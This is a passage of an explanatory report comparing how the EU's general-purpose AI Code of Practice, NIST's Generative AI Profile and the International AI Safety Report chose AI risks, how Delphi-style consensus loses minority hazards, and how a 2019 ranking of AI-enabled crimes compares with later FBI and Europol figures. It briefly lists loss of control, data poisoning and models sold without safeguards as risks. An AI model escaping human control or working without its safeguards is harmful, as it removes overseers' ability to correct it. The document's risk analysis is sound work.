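When the third draft moved it, the chairs answered the expected criticism in advance. They stressed that they considered the removed risks serious, but found them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the EU's data-protection law (GDPR) and its laws on online platforms (the Digital Services Act) and dominant technology companies (the Digital Markets Act).

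The definition supports the chairs' position well. Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications and the model treats people with foreign names unfairly. A much older model could do the same, so the harm is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities. Finding unknown flaws in power-station software is different, because weaker models cannot do it. The bank also knows who applied and whom it turned down, while the model's developer usually does not.

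CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticized this reading of the definition. CDT argued that once a model is powerful enough to fall under these rules, the provider should assess harms from its wide reach as well as from its new abilities. An old bias in a model that thousands of companies build on can affect far more people than the same bias in one company's software. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but became more prejudiced against its speakers. This evidence addresses the chairs' reading directly, because it describes a bias that grows with capability. But it covers only one kind of discrimination, and a risk that grows with capability is not necessarily specific to the most capable models.

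CDT's case about the other laws is stronger. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, not to the underlying models. A product built on a powerful model may fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Even if it falls inside, its maker has to address only the risks it can reduce through the product's design or by providing better technical information about it. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot retrain that model, and the third draft did not require the model's developer to tell the company how it had checked for bias.

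The other laws have gaps too. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers only companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Data-protection law applies to many models, but regulators decide case by case which ones. The chairs' argument also depended on rules that had not yet taken effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

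In March 2025, organisations and researchers including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and 5Rights sent the Commission a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They pointed out that only one of the company safety frameworks the chairs had mentioned made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material, so a Code built around existing company practice would have the same gaps. The signatories also feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign. Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act supported them and had sent their own letter.

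CDT wrongly wrote that the third draft left out environmental risk altogether. The draft names "risk to the environment" among its conditional examples. CDT also appealed to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which counts privacy and environmental harm as "systemic risks". But that report uses the term for broad effects of AI on society, whatever the capabilities of the individual model, so its usage does not settle what the term means in EU law.

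### What companies wanted

Companies did not all want the same list. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, argued in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that focusing on the listed categories would leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence. CDT made a similar complaint, but it wanted model providers to assess those risks, whereas Hugging Face doubted that assessing a model without its context could handle them properly. In its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face objected again to the four required risks, which it thought would shut out smaller developers and researchers.

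*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a statement in the German parliament's lobby register, welcomed some changes but called other provisions too complex and beyond what the AI Act requires. It mainly argued that companies have limited resources for managing risk and should not use them on steps with no clear benefit.

This objection matters because a company has to write scenarios, gather information, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable for every systemic risk it identifies. Adding a fifth required risk to the Code means another round of tests for every new model, while adding a 25th item to a survey takes each respondent a few seconds. Companies therefore have reason to resist additions to the Code even if they agree that the harm is real.

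Critics who took part in the process had no veto. CAIDP, a policy organisation in three of the four working groups, complained that the third draft had downgraded discrimination, privacy and threats to democracy to optional concerns.

### What the final text settled

The critics won a partial change. Under the final Code, a company must always assess the four specified risks. It must also compile its own list of further risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, democratic processes and concentration of power, and then decide which risks on that list are systemic.

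The four required risks and the test for adding others stayed the same. Samwald and colleagues list three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, the first being that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A company can therefore put discrimination on its initial list, then remove it after concluding that older models discriminate too. In *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy*, Karathanasis (2025) asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity of the category.

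The final text of the Code adds concentration of power as an example. Panelists in both the European policy Delphi and the 272-expert study had put this risk near the top. The Code treats it as something a company should consider about its own model, which is an odd fit because the company making the assessment is the one that would gain the power. The Code omits competitive dynamics, which the 272 experts also rated among the most severe risks. A race between companies does not stem from any one model, and a single signatory cannot end it. The legal definition therefore excludes some of the experts' leading concerns, whatever the chairs thought of them.

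### The Code's legal position in December 2026

The Code is voluntary, but providers that decline to sign must still show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way, and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code states that signing it does not prove compliance.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate in August 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, among others. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models that were already on the market.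 As of December 2026, a provider of a new model can therefore be fined for ignoring the model's systemic risks.

Under this arrangement, no signatory can argue that the four risks are irrelevant, whereas a dispute over any other risk starts with whether it is systemic.

### NIST's twelve risks

The US standards agency NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. A presidential order had asked for the profile in October 2023. In summer 2023, NIST had set up a working group that anyone could join, and it grew to about 2,500 members. NIST staff wrote the text, published a draft in April 2024 and took public comments until early June.

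The Profile covers twelve risks:

| Kind of harm | Risks in the Profile |
|---|---|
| Dangerous uses and content | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| Information and security | Confabulation (confident false output); information integrity; information security |
| People and rights | Data privacy; harmful bias and homogenisation; human-AI configuration, such as overreliance |
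| Production and environment | Environmental impacts; intellectual property; value chain and component integration |

This grouping is only for convenience, since NIST lists the risks alphabetically and does not rank them. NIST also leaves each organisation to decide which risks matter for its own products. This made a long list easy to accept, because a hospital whose chatbot has no images can skip the entry on obscene content, and no company has to run a fixed set of tests on all twelve risks.

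NIST limited the Profile to risks for which there was empirical evidence when it was written, and set aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The Profile therefore lists bias but not loss of control. The EU's chairs used nearly the opposite filter, asking what only the most advanced models could do. As a result, the EU requires companies to assess loss of control but leaves discrimination to their judgment. Both lists include weapons, cyberattacks and some form of manipulated information, which meet both tests.

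Neither filter measures how serious a risk is. Surveys show that US experts worry about losing control of AI and that European experts worry about discrimination, though someone who read only the Profile might doubt the first, and someone who read only the Code's four risks might doubt the second.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The report, chaired by Bengio, summarises the science, so it contains no recommendations and binds nobody. The first full edition came out in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, and the second in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100. About thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide the content.

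The International AI Safety Report can include disagreements because its writers don't need every government to agree to each sentence. The 2025 edition reports that experts differ greatly on loss of control. Some consider it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The interim edition of May 2024 also included a note in which the panel member from Ireland objected that its language was too bleak. The EU Code lists "loss of control" as a required risk without describing this range of opinion.

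The report's 2025 edition has thirteen sections on particular risks, including bias, privacy, environmental harm and market concentration. The 2026 edition focuses on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and has eight: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, effects on jobs, and risks to human autonomy.

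This narrowing resembles what happened to the EU Code, though no company had to consent to it. Bias lost its own section because the writers changed the scope, and nothing suggests that they had found it less harmful. The narrowing also weakens an argument civil-society groups made in 2025, that the EU's draft was out of step with an international consensus. A year later, the main document they cited had moved towards the EU's emphasis. However, the 2026 edition gives human autonomy its own section, while the Code had dropped human agency from its examples.

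### How the three processes compare

| | EU Code of Practice | NIST Generative AI Profile | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could speak | Nearly 1,000 stakeholders, with extra workshops for providers | About 2,500 working-group members, and the public through comments | Invited experts, and a panel nominated by governments and international bodies |
| Who decided | Independent chairs on the text, then the Commission and member states on its adequacy | NIST staff | The chair and the writers |
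| Record of dissent | Chairs' notes on changes, and critics' own letters | Public comments, outside the Profile | Ranges of expert opinion in the text |
| Who has to act on it | Companies that sign | Nobody | Nobody |
| How the list changes | Review by the AI Office, and companies must sign the new version | NIST can issue a new version | Each new edition |

How open each process was had little effect on how much disagreement its final text recorded. The EU process and the NIST working group had far more contributors than the International AI Safety Report, but the report describes disagreement best. This is probably because the texts serve different purposes. A company needs to know whether it must assess a risk, so guidance for companies has to settle that question even when experts differ, whereas a scientific summary can leave it open.

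The EU could keep the clear list and still record the dispute. For example, the AI Office could publish how many submissions from each kind of participant supported each required risk. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) already asked respondents what kind of organisation they represented. These counts could not be treated as votes, because anyone can organise a letter campaign, but they would show whether the chairs had followed or overruled the participants.

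The three lists also differ in how easily they can change. The International AI Safety Report can add a risk every year, and published two shorter updates between its first and second editions. NIST can revise its Profile at any time, which exposes it to politics. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework that the Profile accompanies. Applying the same instruction to the Profile would affect at least its entries on information integrity, bias and environmental impacts, whatever the evidence for them.

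The EU's list is harder to change. The third draft recommended a full review every two years, with emergency updates if there was an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm. The chairs had not decided how emergency updates would work and asked participants for ideas. Any new version would also need new signatures, so a company that objected to adding a fifth required risk could stay with the old text or leave. Until the Code is revised, a new danger can enter it only if a company puts it on its own list of further risks. The third draft suggested expert interviews and panels as one way for companies to gather information, but companies would choose the experts.

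## How consensus methods lose unusual hazards

The chairs of the EU Code dropped hazards in public drafts, so critics could see what had been removed and object. In a Delphi study or a survey, a hazard can disappear without a public record. The hazards most likely to disappear are those that a few panel members consider serious and most do not. Many of these are probably false alarms, but the usual procedures can also remove good warnings, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the hazard is.

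Most of the evidence on how items get lost comes from medicine, where researchers use Delphi studies to choose "core outcomes", the results that every trial in a field should report, such as survival. Like the organisers of an AI risk panel, they start with many candidates and need a short list.

### Before the panel votes

An open first round keeps the organisers from imposing their own list, but Sinha, Smyth and Williamson found that most of the 15 core-outcome studies they reviewed in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* (2011) did not have one. They warned that a ready-made list may overstate the importance of whatever researchers already favour. A list of AI risks compiled from published documents is similarly biased towards hazards that somebody has already written about.

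Organisers also lose items by merging them. *Core outcomes in neonatology* (Webbe, Duffy and colleagues, 2019) looked for core outcomes for research on newborn babies in hospital. Literature reviews found 362 outcomes. A steering group removed 19 duplicates and merged 239 others into related items, which left 104. Few people would rate 362 items, so some merging is unavoidable, but a merged hazard gets the rating of its new category. In the 272-expert study, a panelist worried about AI agents colluding to fix prices would have had to rate "multi-agent risks", which also covers cascading failures and security weaknesses.

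Organisers can also treat new suggestions as duplicates. For a checklist on reporting medical trials, panelists proposed several items that the organisers left out, often because existing items already covered them or could do so after rewording (*Methods and results used in the development of a consensus-driven extension*). That may have been correct, but a panelist who sees a difference that the organisers don't can't vote on whether to include the item.

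### What a threshold deletes

Suppose 20 experts rate a hazard from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Eighteen rate it 1 and two rate it 5, so the median is 1 and the mean is 1.4. A rule that requires a median of at least 3 removes the hazard. That is the right result if the two misread the question. But if they are the only panel members who have studied the hazard, many of the other 18 ratings may mean "I have never come across this", and taking the median treats them as judgments that the hazard is negligible.

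The table applies other rules to the same 20 answers, counting 4 and 5 as high ratings and 1 and 2 as low. The medical studies that use such rules have longer scales.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete if the median is below 3 | Deleted (median 1) |
| Delete if half the panel or less rates it high | Deleted (10% high) |
| Delete if at least 70% rate it low and at most 15% rate it high | Deleted (90% low, 10% high) |
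| The same, but every group must meet both conditions, and the two specialists are a group | Kept for discussion (all the specialists rate it high) |
| Count only the specialists' ratings | Kept, with the highest possible score |

The half-the-panel rule comes from *Development of a Core Outcome Set for the Benefits and Adverse Events*, a plan for a study of acute heart failure. It would drop an outcome that exactly half the panel considered critical. *Practice Areas, Skills, and Core Competencies of Advanced Practice Physiotherapists*, a 2026 plan for a German study, gives items with 31 to 69 percent agreement another round and excludes any that stay in that range. An item could therefore be excluded even if two-thirds of the panel supported it.

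The rule about groups comes from *A protocol for the development of core outcome sets for effectiveness trials*, which concerns kidney cancer. The rule protects a minority only if the organisers treat that minority as a separate group, so it does not protect two specialists grouped with 18 generalists.

Requiring every group to agree also makes it harder for an item to reach the final list. In the study of newborn babies, an outcome passed the survey only if more than 70 percent of each of four groups called it critical and less than 15 percent of each gave it a low score. Average scores had a correlation of 0.96 between doctors and researchers, but only 0.51 between parents and doctors. Four of the ten outcomes that parents and former patients scored highest are missing from the final set of 12: bonding with the baby, pain, suffering and parental involvement. Doctors and researchers each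 lost one of their top ten. Some of these outcomes may have passed the survey and been dropped at the 16-person meeting that voted on the final list.

### Who leaves between rounds

If the two specialists in the example quit after the first round, the study reports perfect agreement. Sinha and colleagues thought that people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave.

The evidence for this is mixed. In the study of newborn babies, parents and former patients made up 59 percent of the people who started but only 31 percent of those who finished, though Webbe and colleagues suspected that caring duties were the reason. People who left after the first round had scored 19 outcomes differently from those who stayed, but 17 of these differences did not affect whether the outcome passed. The consensus meeting discussed the other two outcomes. In *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive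 Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*, the panel shrank from 74 people to 38, but there was no significant difference between the ratings of those who left and those who stayed.

That kind of test can easily miss a few dissenters, because it compares averages. Suppose 3 of the 74 had rated an item 5 and everyone else had rated it 1. If all three dissenters were among the 36 who left, the leavers would average 1.33 and the stayers 1.00. That difference would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the researchers used a much stricter one.

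A better check is to look at what happened to the people who gave the most extreme ratings. Organisers can also invite everyone to each round, even people who missed the last one, as *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* proposes. Its organisers also plan to test whether their final list would change if they counted only the people who answered particular rounds. If the AI study's public data include each round's answers, anyone could run the same checks on the experts who dropped out.

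### AI welfare in the 272-expert study

Saeri and colleagues avoided some of these problems because generalists could not outvote specialists on severity and no threshold applied to it. But the severity scale did not fit one of the 24 risks, AI welfare, which concerns how people treat AI systems that might be sentient (able to feel).

Forty-eight experts said they had relevant knowledge of AI welfare. None of the scale's ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system, so the instructions were to adapt the column on human and civil rights. That column rates severe restrictions on thousands of people as minor harm and a rights catastrophe affecting millions across continents as catastrophic. To adapt it, an expert would have to decide whether a million running copies of one model are a million possible victims or one. In their comments, experts said they found adapting the column difficult.

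The rest of the survey had the same gap. AI systems were not among the seven kinds of people and organisations that could be vulnerable, nor among the 14 sectors. When experts rated who was responsible, some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to humans.

The published comments also show that the label covered two hazards. AI systems might suffer, or people might wrongly believe they do and make bad decisions as a result, such as trusting an AI system's advice because it seems to have feelings. An expert who had published on the subject thought the second far more likely. Another thought catastrophically bad decisions about AI rights were reasonably likely in the 2030s, after the study's five-year period.

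A third expert was more than 99.999 percent sure there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, the total harm might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming so far. The scale cannot express this view. If the 100 points come in whole numbers, the smallest nonzero chance an expert can give a catastrophe is 1 percent, at least a thousand times too high for this expert. The scale's top level also gives no extra weight to harms far worse than a million deaths.

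Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts of severity, vulnerability and responsibility and put its ratings in the supplement. They warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. But they counted AI welfare when reporting that all 24 risks have at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, so that result rests partly on ratings they considered unreliable.

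AI welfare may still not be a serious risk, and three of the five published comments call sentience in AI systems very unlikely. But readers cannot tell how much of the low score comes from that opinion and how much from the form. Saeri and colleagues add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

### Warnings that consensus played down

The best-known complaint that consensus hides extreme possibilities comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes its reports through negotiation and review, not Delphi rounds. According to Grist's *climate change the limits of consensus*, 600 authors wrote the 2007 report on the physical science, which received 30,000 review comments and was condensed into a 21-page summary. The summary lowered the upper limit of projected sea-level rise this century from 0.89 to 0.59 metres. It added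 that larger values "cannot be excluded", because scientists understood too little about how fast ice sheets might flow into the sea.

In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that policymakers needed to know about the extreme possibilities that consensus may leave out. The previous IPCC summary had given a figure for the West Antarctic ice sheet's possible contribution to sea level after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention the ice sheet. Oppenheimer and colleagues presumed that the summary's writers could not agree because the available models were inadequate (Grist). Poor understanding of a danger had therefore made the official range look narrower.

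Other scientists disputed this account in a reply in early 2008, listed in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called several of the statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had understated the risk. The IPCC's next report, in 2013, included an estimate for faster ice flow and raised the upper limit of its projected range to 0.98 metres. This supports the IPCC's critics on the range, although nobody will know the actual rise for decades.

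John Mercer had already suggested in 1978 that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. The climate scientist James Hansen recalled that people who called Mercer alarmist were treated as more authoritative. He also thought that cautious scientists were better at getting funding (Hansen, 2007). This is one person's impression, and Hansen conceded that it was not obvious at the time who was right.

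In 2010 a European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) panel kept the safe daily intake of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, at 0.05 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. FoodNavigator's *EFSA rejects bisphenol A concerns, reconfirms TDI* (2010) reports that one of the 21 members dissented. This member agreed that the new studies could not justify a lower limit, but wanted the existing one to be temporary because some of the studies suggested harm at lower doses (EFSA).

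The verdict on a lone warning can depend on when someone judges it. EFSA (2015) made the limit temporary and cut it to 4 micrograms, less than a tenth of the old figure, but still found no health concern at any age. Someone judging the dissent then could have concluded that it was right about the uncertainty and wrong about the danger. In 2023 EFSA cut the limit again, about 20,000-fold, and concluded that exposure was a health concern, though the European Medicines Agency and Germany's risk-assessment institute disagreed with its method.

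### What a false alarm costs

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember ignored warnings that later gained support and forget those that came to nothing. A fair test would collect every minority warning from a set of old panels and count how many proved correct, but nobody seems to have done this. Dalkey's experiments give some reason to side with the majority, since the students who changed their answers had been less accurate, but none of the students was a specialist.

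A warning can be worth keeping even if it is probably wrong. On the severity scale that Saeri's team used, a 5 can mean more than a million deaths. If the two specialists in the example have a 1 percent chance of being right, the hazard has an expected toll of at least 10,000 deaths, while a hazard that all 20 experts rate 3 would cause fewer than 100. If the specialists' chance of being right is one in a million, their hazard's expected toll could be as low as one death. The comparison therefore depends on how far to trust the specialists, which the median does not show.

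The same arithmetic would let anyone keep a hazard on the list by making a frightening enough claim. Organisers therefore need another test, such as asking the dissenters to explain step by step how the harm would happen and what evidence would change their minds.

The effort wasted on a false alarm depends on how the organisers respond to it. Suppose a minority of panellists flags 40 hazards, and five people spend half a day examining each. That takes 100 person-days. If one in 20 of the hazards is real, finding each real one takes 50 person-days, which is worthwhile if it could kill thousands. Requiring every AI company to test every new model for all 40 would take far more work and divert staff from better-supported risks. So it makes sense to set a much lower bar for investigating a hazard than for imposing legal duties.

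### Ways to keep dissent

An open first round is the simplest way to get unusual hazards onto the list. Organisers who start from a prepared list can still invite additions, and they usually get some. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* describes a list of 41 items for a reporting guideline that gained seven more after the panel's first round. These figures don't show whether the additions were any good. If organisers published a log of every suggestion and the item it was merged into, the people who made the suggestions could check the merging.

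Organisers can also keep a separate list of hazards that few members rate highly but that those members consider severe. Webbe and colleagues did something similar by sending any outcome that at least 70 percent of one group called critical to the consensus meeting, even if the other groups disagreed. This added 21 outcomes to the 15 that had passed the survey and the two from the check on dropouts. Each of the 38 then needed 70 percent of the vote at the meeting, and only 12 got it. Reconsidering a hazard therefore offers it little protection if the same kind of majority decides again. Instead, a few outside specialists could write a short assessment of the hazard, and the organisers could publish it whatever the panel thought.

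Reporting the spread of ratings takes almost no extra work. In the example, "median 1, with two of 20 rating it 5" would prompt readers to ask why two people rated the hazard so high. Yet Sinha and colleagues found that only 7 of their 15 studies reported how ratings were distributed in the final round, and none gave the results of every round for every item. Reporting the share of ratings at the top of the scale is especially useful for hazards, because the example's mean of 1.4 could also come from 12 ratings of 1 and eight of 2.

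A minority report gives the dissenters' reasons as well as their number. The 2010 dissent on bisphenol A was public, so anyone could compare it with the later decisions, though there is no evidence that it caused them. The dissenting member asked only for a temporary limit, which the panel could have granted without accepting that the chemical was harmful. EFSA used its 2015 temporary limit in much this way. Its experts analysed the uncertainties one by one, factored them into the limit and promised to reconsider it when a large American study was finished (EFSA's *No consumer health risk from bisphenol A exposure*). An AI panel could likewise set a date or specify a test result that would prompt it to review each hazard flagged by a minority.

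Repeated rounds can also show which disagreements last. In *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, an editorial for intensive-care researchers, Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) argue that items that still divide a panel after several rounds point to real disagreement, and that organisers should report them as rigorously as the items the panel agrees on. In the study of the checklist for medical trials, 6 of the 27 items were still unresolved after three rounds. If the two specialists still rate the hazard 5 after reading everyone else's reasons, misreading is a less likely explanation, though stubbornness is still possible.

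A policy Delphi includes much of this by design, but it can only show which disagreements last if panelists rate the same items again. No trial seems to have compared these remedies by running matched panels on hazards whose outcomes the organisers already knew.

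## How older expert rankings compare with what happened

Several groups of experts listed or ranked AI harms before 2022, long enough ago to compare some of their judgments with events. The best case for comparison is a ranking of AI-enabled crimes from a 2019 workshop at University College London (UCL), because the police have since begun to count some of those crimes.

### What a fair check requires

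People who rank risks seldom write down what would count as a correct prediction. Whoever scores the ranking later has to set those criteria before looking at the evidence, and has to keep to the original wording. For example, if a panel ranked "driverless vehicles as weapons", an attack in which a terrorist drives a truck into a crowd doesn't count, even if the harm is similar. Reading "tailored phishing" as any scam that involves a chatbot would be too loose, because nearly everything would then count.

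Whether a prediction has failed depends on its time horizon. The 2019 workshop looked up to 15 years ahead, so a predicted crime that has not appeared by December 2026 could still appear by early 2034. With a five-year horizon, the same prediction would already be wrong.

A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. A city that reads about vehicle attacks may put up barriers that stop them. But this could be said of any warning that didn't come true, so the claim needs evidence that somebody acted because of the warning.

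Vague items look more accurate in hindsight than they were. A scorer in 2026 who reads "audio/video impersonation" thinks of cloned voices on the telephone, which may not be what the panel had in mind. Scoring the items without knowing the panel's ranking would help, but nobody seems to have done this for an AI ranking. The verdicts below are therefore judgments that another scorer could dispute. A harm that was already common when the panel met should not count as a successful prediction.

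Finally, a harm can occur without being among the worst. If a panel ranks ten harms and all ten occur, the panel was right to warn about each of them but could still have ranked them in the wrong order. Checking the order requires measuring all ten on the same scale, and hardly anyone collects such data.

### The workshop on AI and future crime

A different UCL team from the one that surveyed AI researchers ran the workshop over two days in February 2019. Fourteen of the 31 delegates came from universities, ten from the police, defence and other public bodies, and seven from companies. Nearly all worked in Britain. UCL announced the results in August 2020 in *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat*.

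The organisers had collected possible crimes from research papers, the news and fiction, and delegates could add their own. Six mixed groups then rated each crime on its harm, the criminal's profit (which could be terror instead of money), how achievable it was, and how hard it would be to defeat. The groups judged harm as if the crime had succeeded, so that doubts about feasibility would not also lower the harm score.

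For each criterion, a group placed the crimes on a grid of 16 squares in seven columns, with one square in each outer column and four in the middle column. Only one crime could be rated the most harmful, so nobody could rate everything as serious. The drawback, as with best-worst scaling, is that the ratings are only relative.

The organisers averaged the groups' ratings and put the four criteria on a common scale. They then added achievability to difficulty of defeat, added harm to profit, and took the lower of the two sums as the crime's score. For example, a crime with 1.5 for achievability, 1.0 for difficulty of defeat, −0.8 for harm and 0.3 for profit has sums of 2.5 and −0.5, so it scores −0.5. A crime that is easy to commit and hard to stop can therefore rank low if it does little harm.

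| Concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation (first overall); driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Misuse of military robots; "snake oil" (selling fake AI); data poisoning; learning-based cyberattacks; autonomous attack drones; online eviction (cutting someone off from online services); tricking face recognition; market bombing (manipulating markets through targeted trades) |
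| Low | Bias exploitation (gaming recommendation algorithms); burglar bots; evading AI detection; AI-written fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forgery (last overall) |

The organisers gave the number of categories as 18 in their summary but described 20. They called the scoring only broadly indicative and thought that concerns of the time, such as election interference, had influenced the delegates. During the workshop, news broke that OpenAI was withholding a text generator because it might be misused. The organisers cited this as evidence that AI-written fake news was highly achievable.

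### Impersonation and phishing

The delegates imagined criminals posing as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents, or faking a voice on the telephone to get into a secure system. Both kinds of deception now happen. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers internet crime complaints, describes calls that use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in distress, and job applicants who fake their voices in online interviews, apparently to reach company networks. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes AI-assisted impersonation of bank helpdesks and police officers. The workshop's organisers thought changing people's habits might be the only effective defence, and INTERPOL (2026) has since run a campaign warning the public about scammers who mimic friends, colleagues and relatives.

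It is harder to show that impersonation deserved first place. In 2025, the first year it counted them, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI. The losses came to 893 million dollars, about 4 percent of the nearly 21 billion dollars that victims reported losing to cybercrime, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for 632 million dollars of the AI-related losses. Some of those scams used fake videos of celebrities, which is impersonation, and others used AI to hold thousands of personalised conversations, which is closer to tailored phishing. The FBI sorts crimes by type of fraud, while the workshop sorted most of them by technique, so the figures do not show which technique did more damage. Distress calls, the closest match to the delegates' example, cost victims just over 5 million dollars.

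These figures could also be too low or too high. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise that AI was involved, but a complaint can mention AI because the fraudster promised an AI trading program that never existed. The breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints.

Tailored phishing has happened too. According to Europol, generative AI lets criminal networks outside the EU quickly write large numbers of personalised stories aimed at EU citizens. Only 803 of the 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, but few people can tell whether AI wrote a message.

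The trend in phishing overall is more suggestive. Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints to the FBI fell by about a third, while reported losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. The average loss per complaint rose from about $63 to more than $1,100. This fits a shift from mass mailings to fewer, better-targeted messages, but AI may not be the cause, and people may have stopped reporting small cases.

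### Blackmail and fake news

The delegates expected AI to search emails, browsing histories and social media for each victim's weak point, and then to write the threats. Blackmail has grown. Europol cites figures from an American clearing house, which received 13,842 reports of financial sexual extortion of children in the first half of 2024 and 23,593 in the first half of 2025. But Europol says the offenders mostly exploit images that the children made themselves, which requires manipulation but not AI.

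The organisers also foresaw faked evidence, which has better support. Fortune (2025) reported that Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime described criminals using synthetic media to blackmail and discredit people. Extortion was the second most common type of crime among the AI-related complaints in the FBI's figures, with 1,764 cases, but the losses came to less than 3 million dollars. The warning was partly right, since the crime is common and AI sometimes helps, but these records don't show automated searches for secrets on the scale the delegates imagined.

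AI-written fake news also exists. In August 2024 OpenAI closed accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write articles for websites posing as American news outlets. Most of the operation's social media posts drew little or no response. The delegates had rated the harm as high because fake news could influence votes, and that effect remains unproven.

### Driverless vehicles and AI-controlled systems

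People still drive the vehicles used in terrorist attacks. On New Year's Day 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans, killing 14 people. Zahn (2025), in *A self-driving car 'never would've accelerated,' experts say of New Orleans attack*, quoted experts who thought an autonomous car's safety systems would have prevented the attack. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Into the Crowd* describes attacks in Munich and Mannheim in the next two months, both carried out by men driving cars. In August 2025, an amendment published by the US House Rules Committee (2025) still listed the misuse of autonomous vehicles among "potential future threats".

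The workshop's scoring rule partly explains the high rank. Delegates thought existing barriers and traffic restrictions would stop a driverless attack fairly easily, but they also rated such attacks as highly achievable. Because the organisers added the two scores, high achievability could offset the ease of stopping an attack. Delegates gave the high achievability rating even though fully driverless cars were not yet available and the organisers expected that attackers would have to override extensive safety systems.

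Prevention is a weak explanation here. In 2017, before the workshop, the US House of Representatives passed a bill requiring self-driving cars to have defences against hacking, partly because of vehicle attacks, as Consumer Watchdog reported. The bill never became law. Cities put up barriers against human drivers, and these may well have saved lives in ordinary attacks. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *Rising Vehicle Ramming Threats Pose Ongoing Continuing Risk, New Report Warns* attributes the slow growth in deaths, even as attacks become more frequent, partly to better protection at public events.

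There is similarly little sign of criminals disrupting AI-controlled systems to cause blackouts, traffic gridlock or food shortages. Europol describes a pro-Russian group that overloads websites and seems to be moving towards attacks on industrial control systems, but these need not involve AI. The delegates had doubted that such attacks were easy, because attackers would need detailed knowledge of the systems or access to them.

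### The lower-ranked crimes

Some crimes that worried the delegates less have clearly happened. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI, which the workshop's list calls "snake oil". The same year, the US Federal Trade Commission banned fake reviews, including those written by AI. The delegates thought fake reviews would do little damage, and no evidence contradicts this.

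Of the crimes the delegates ranked, learning-based cyberattacks are the most likely to have been placed too low. The delegates considered them harmful and profitable but were unsure whether criminals could carry them out. Europol now describes AI tools that help criminals assemble ransomware, and language models sold on the dark web without the usual safeguards. Europol is less clear about attacks that run by themselves. One chapter calls AI agents a developing driver of crime, while the outlook describes criminals who have already begun to use agents that can carry out whole operations. Only 16 ransomware complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, with no recorded losses, but victims can seldom tell whether the attacker used AI to write the software.

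Stalking ranked low because the delegates thought it could not be done on a large scale. But the FBI received 763 complaints of harassment or stalking that mentioned AI, almost as many as for phishing. They involved only $1.4 million, but money is a poor measure of a crime whose main damage is fear. The FBI's category is also broader than the workshop's, which was defined as using AI to track a person's location and activity.

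Forgery ranked last, partly because the AI of 2019 could only roughly imitate a painter's style. The FBI's 63 AI-related complaints about counterfeits and copyright involved $10.1 million, about as much as all the AI-related phishing complaints. These cases may have little to do with fake art, so they are weak evidence against the ranking. The organisers were probably right that making a convincing physical painting is a different problem from making a digital image.

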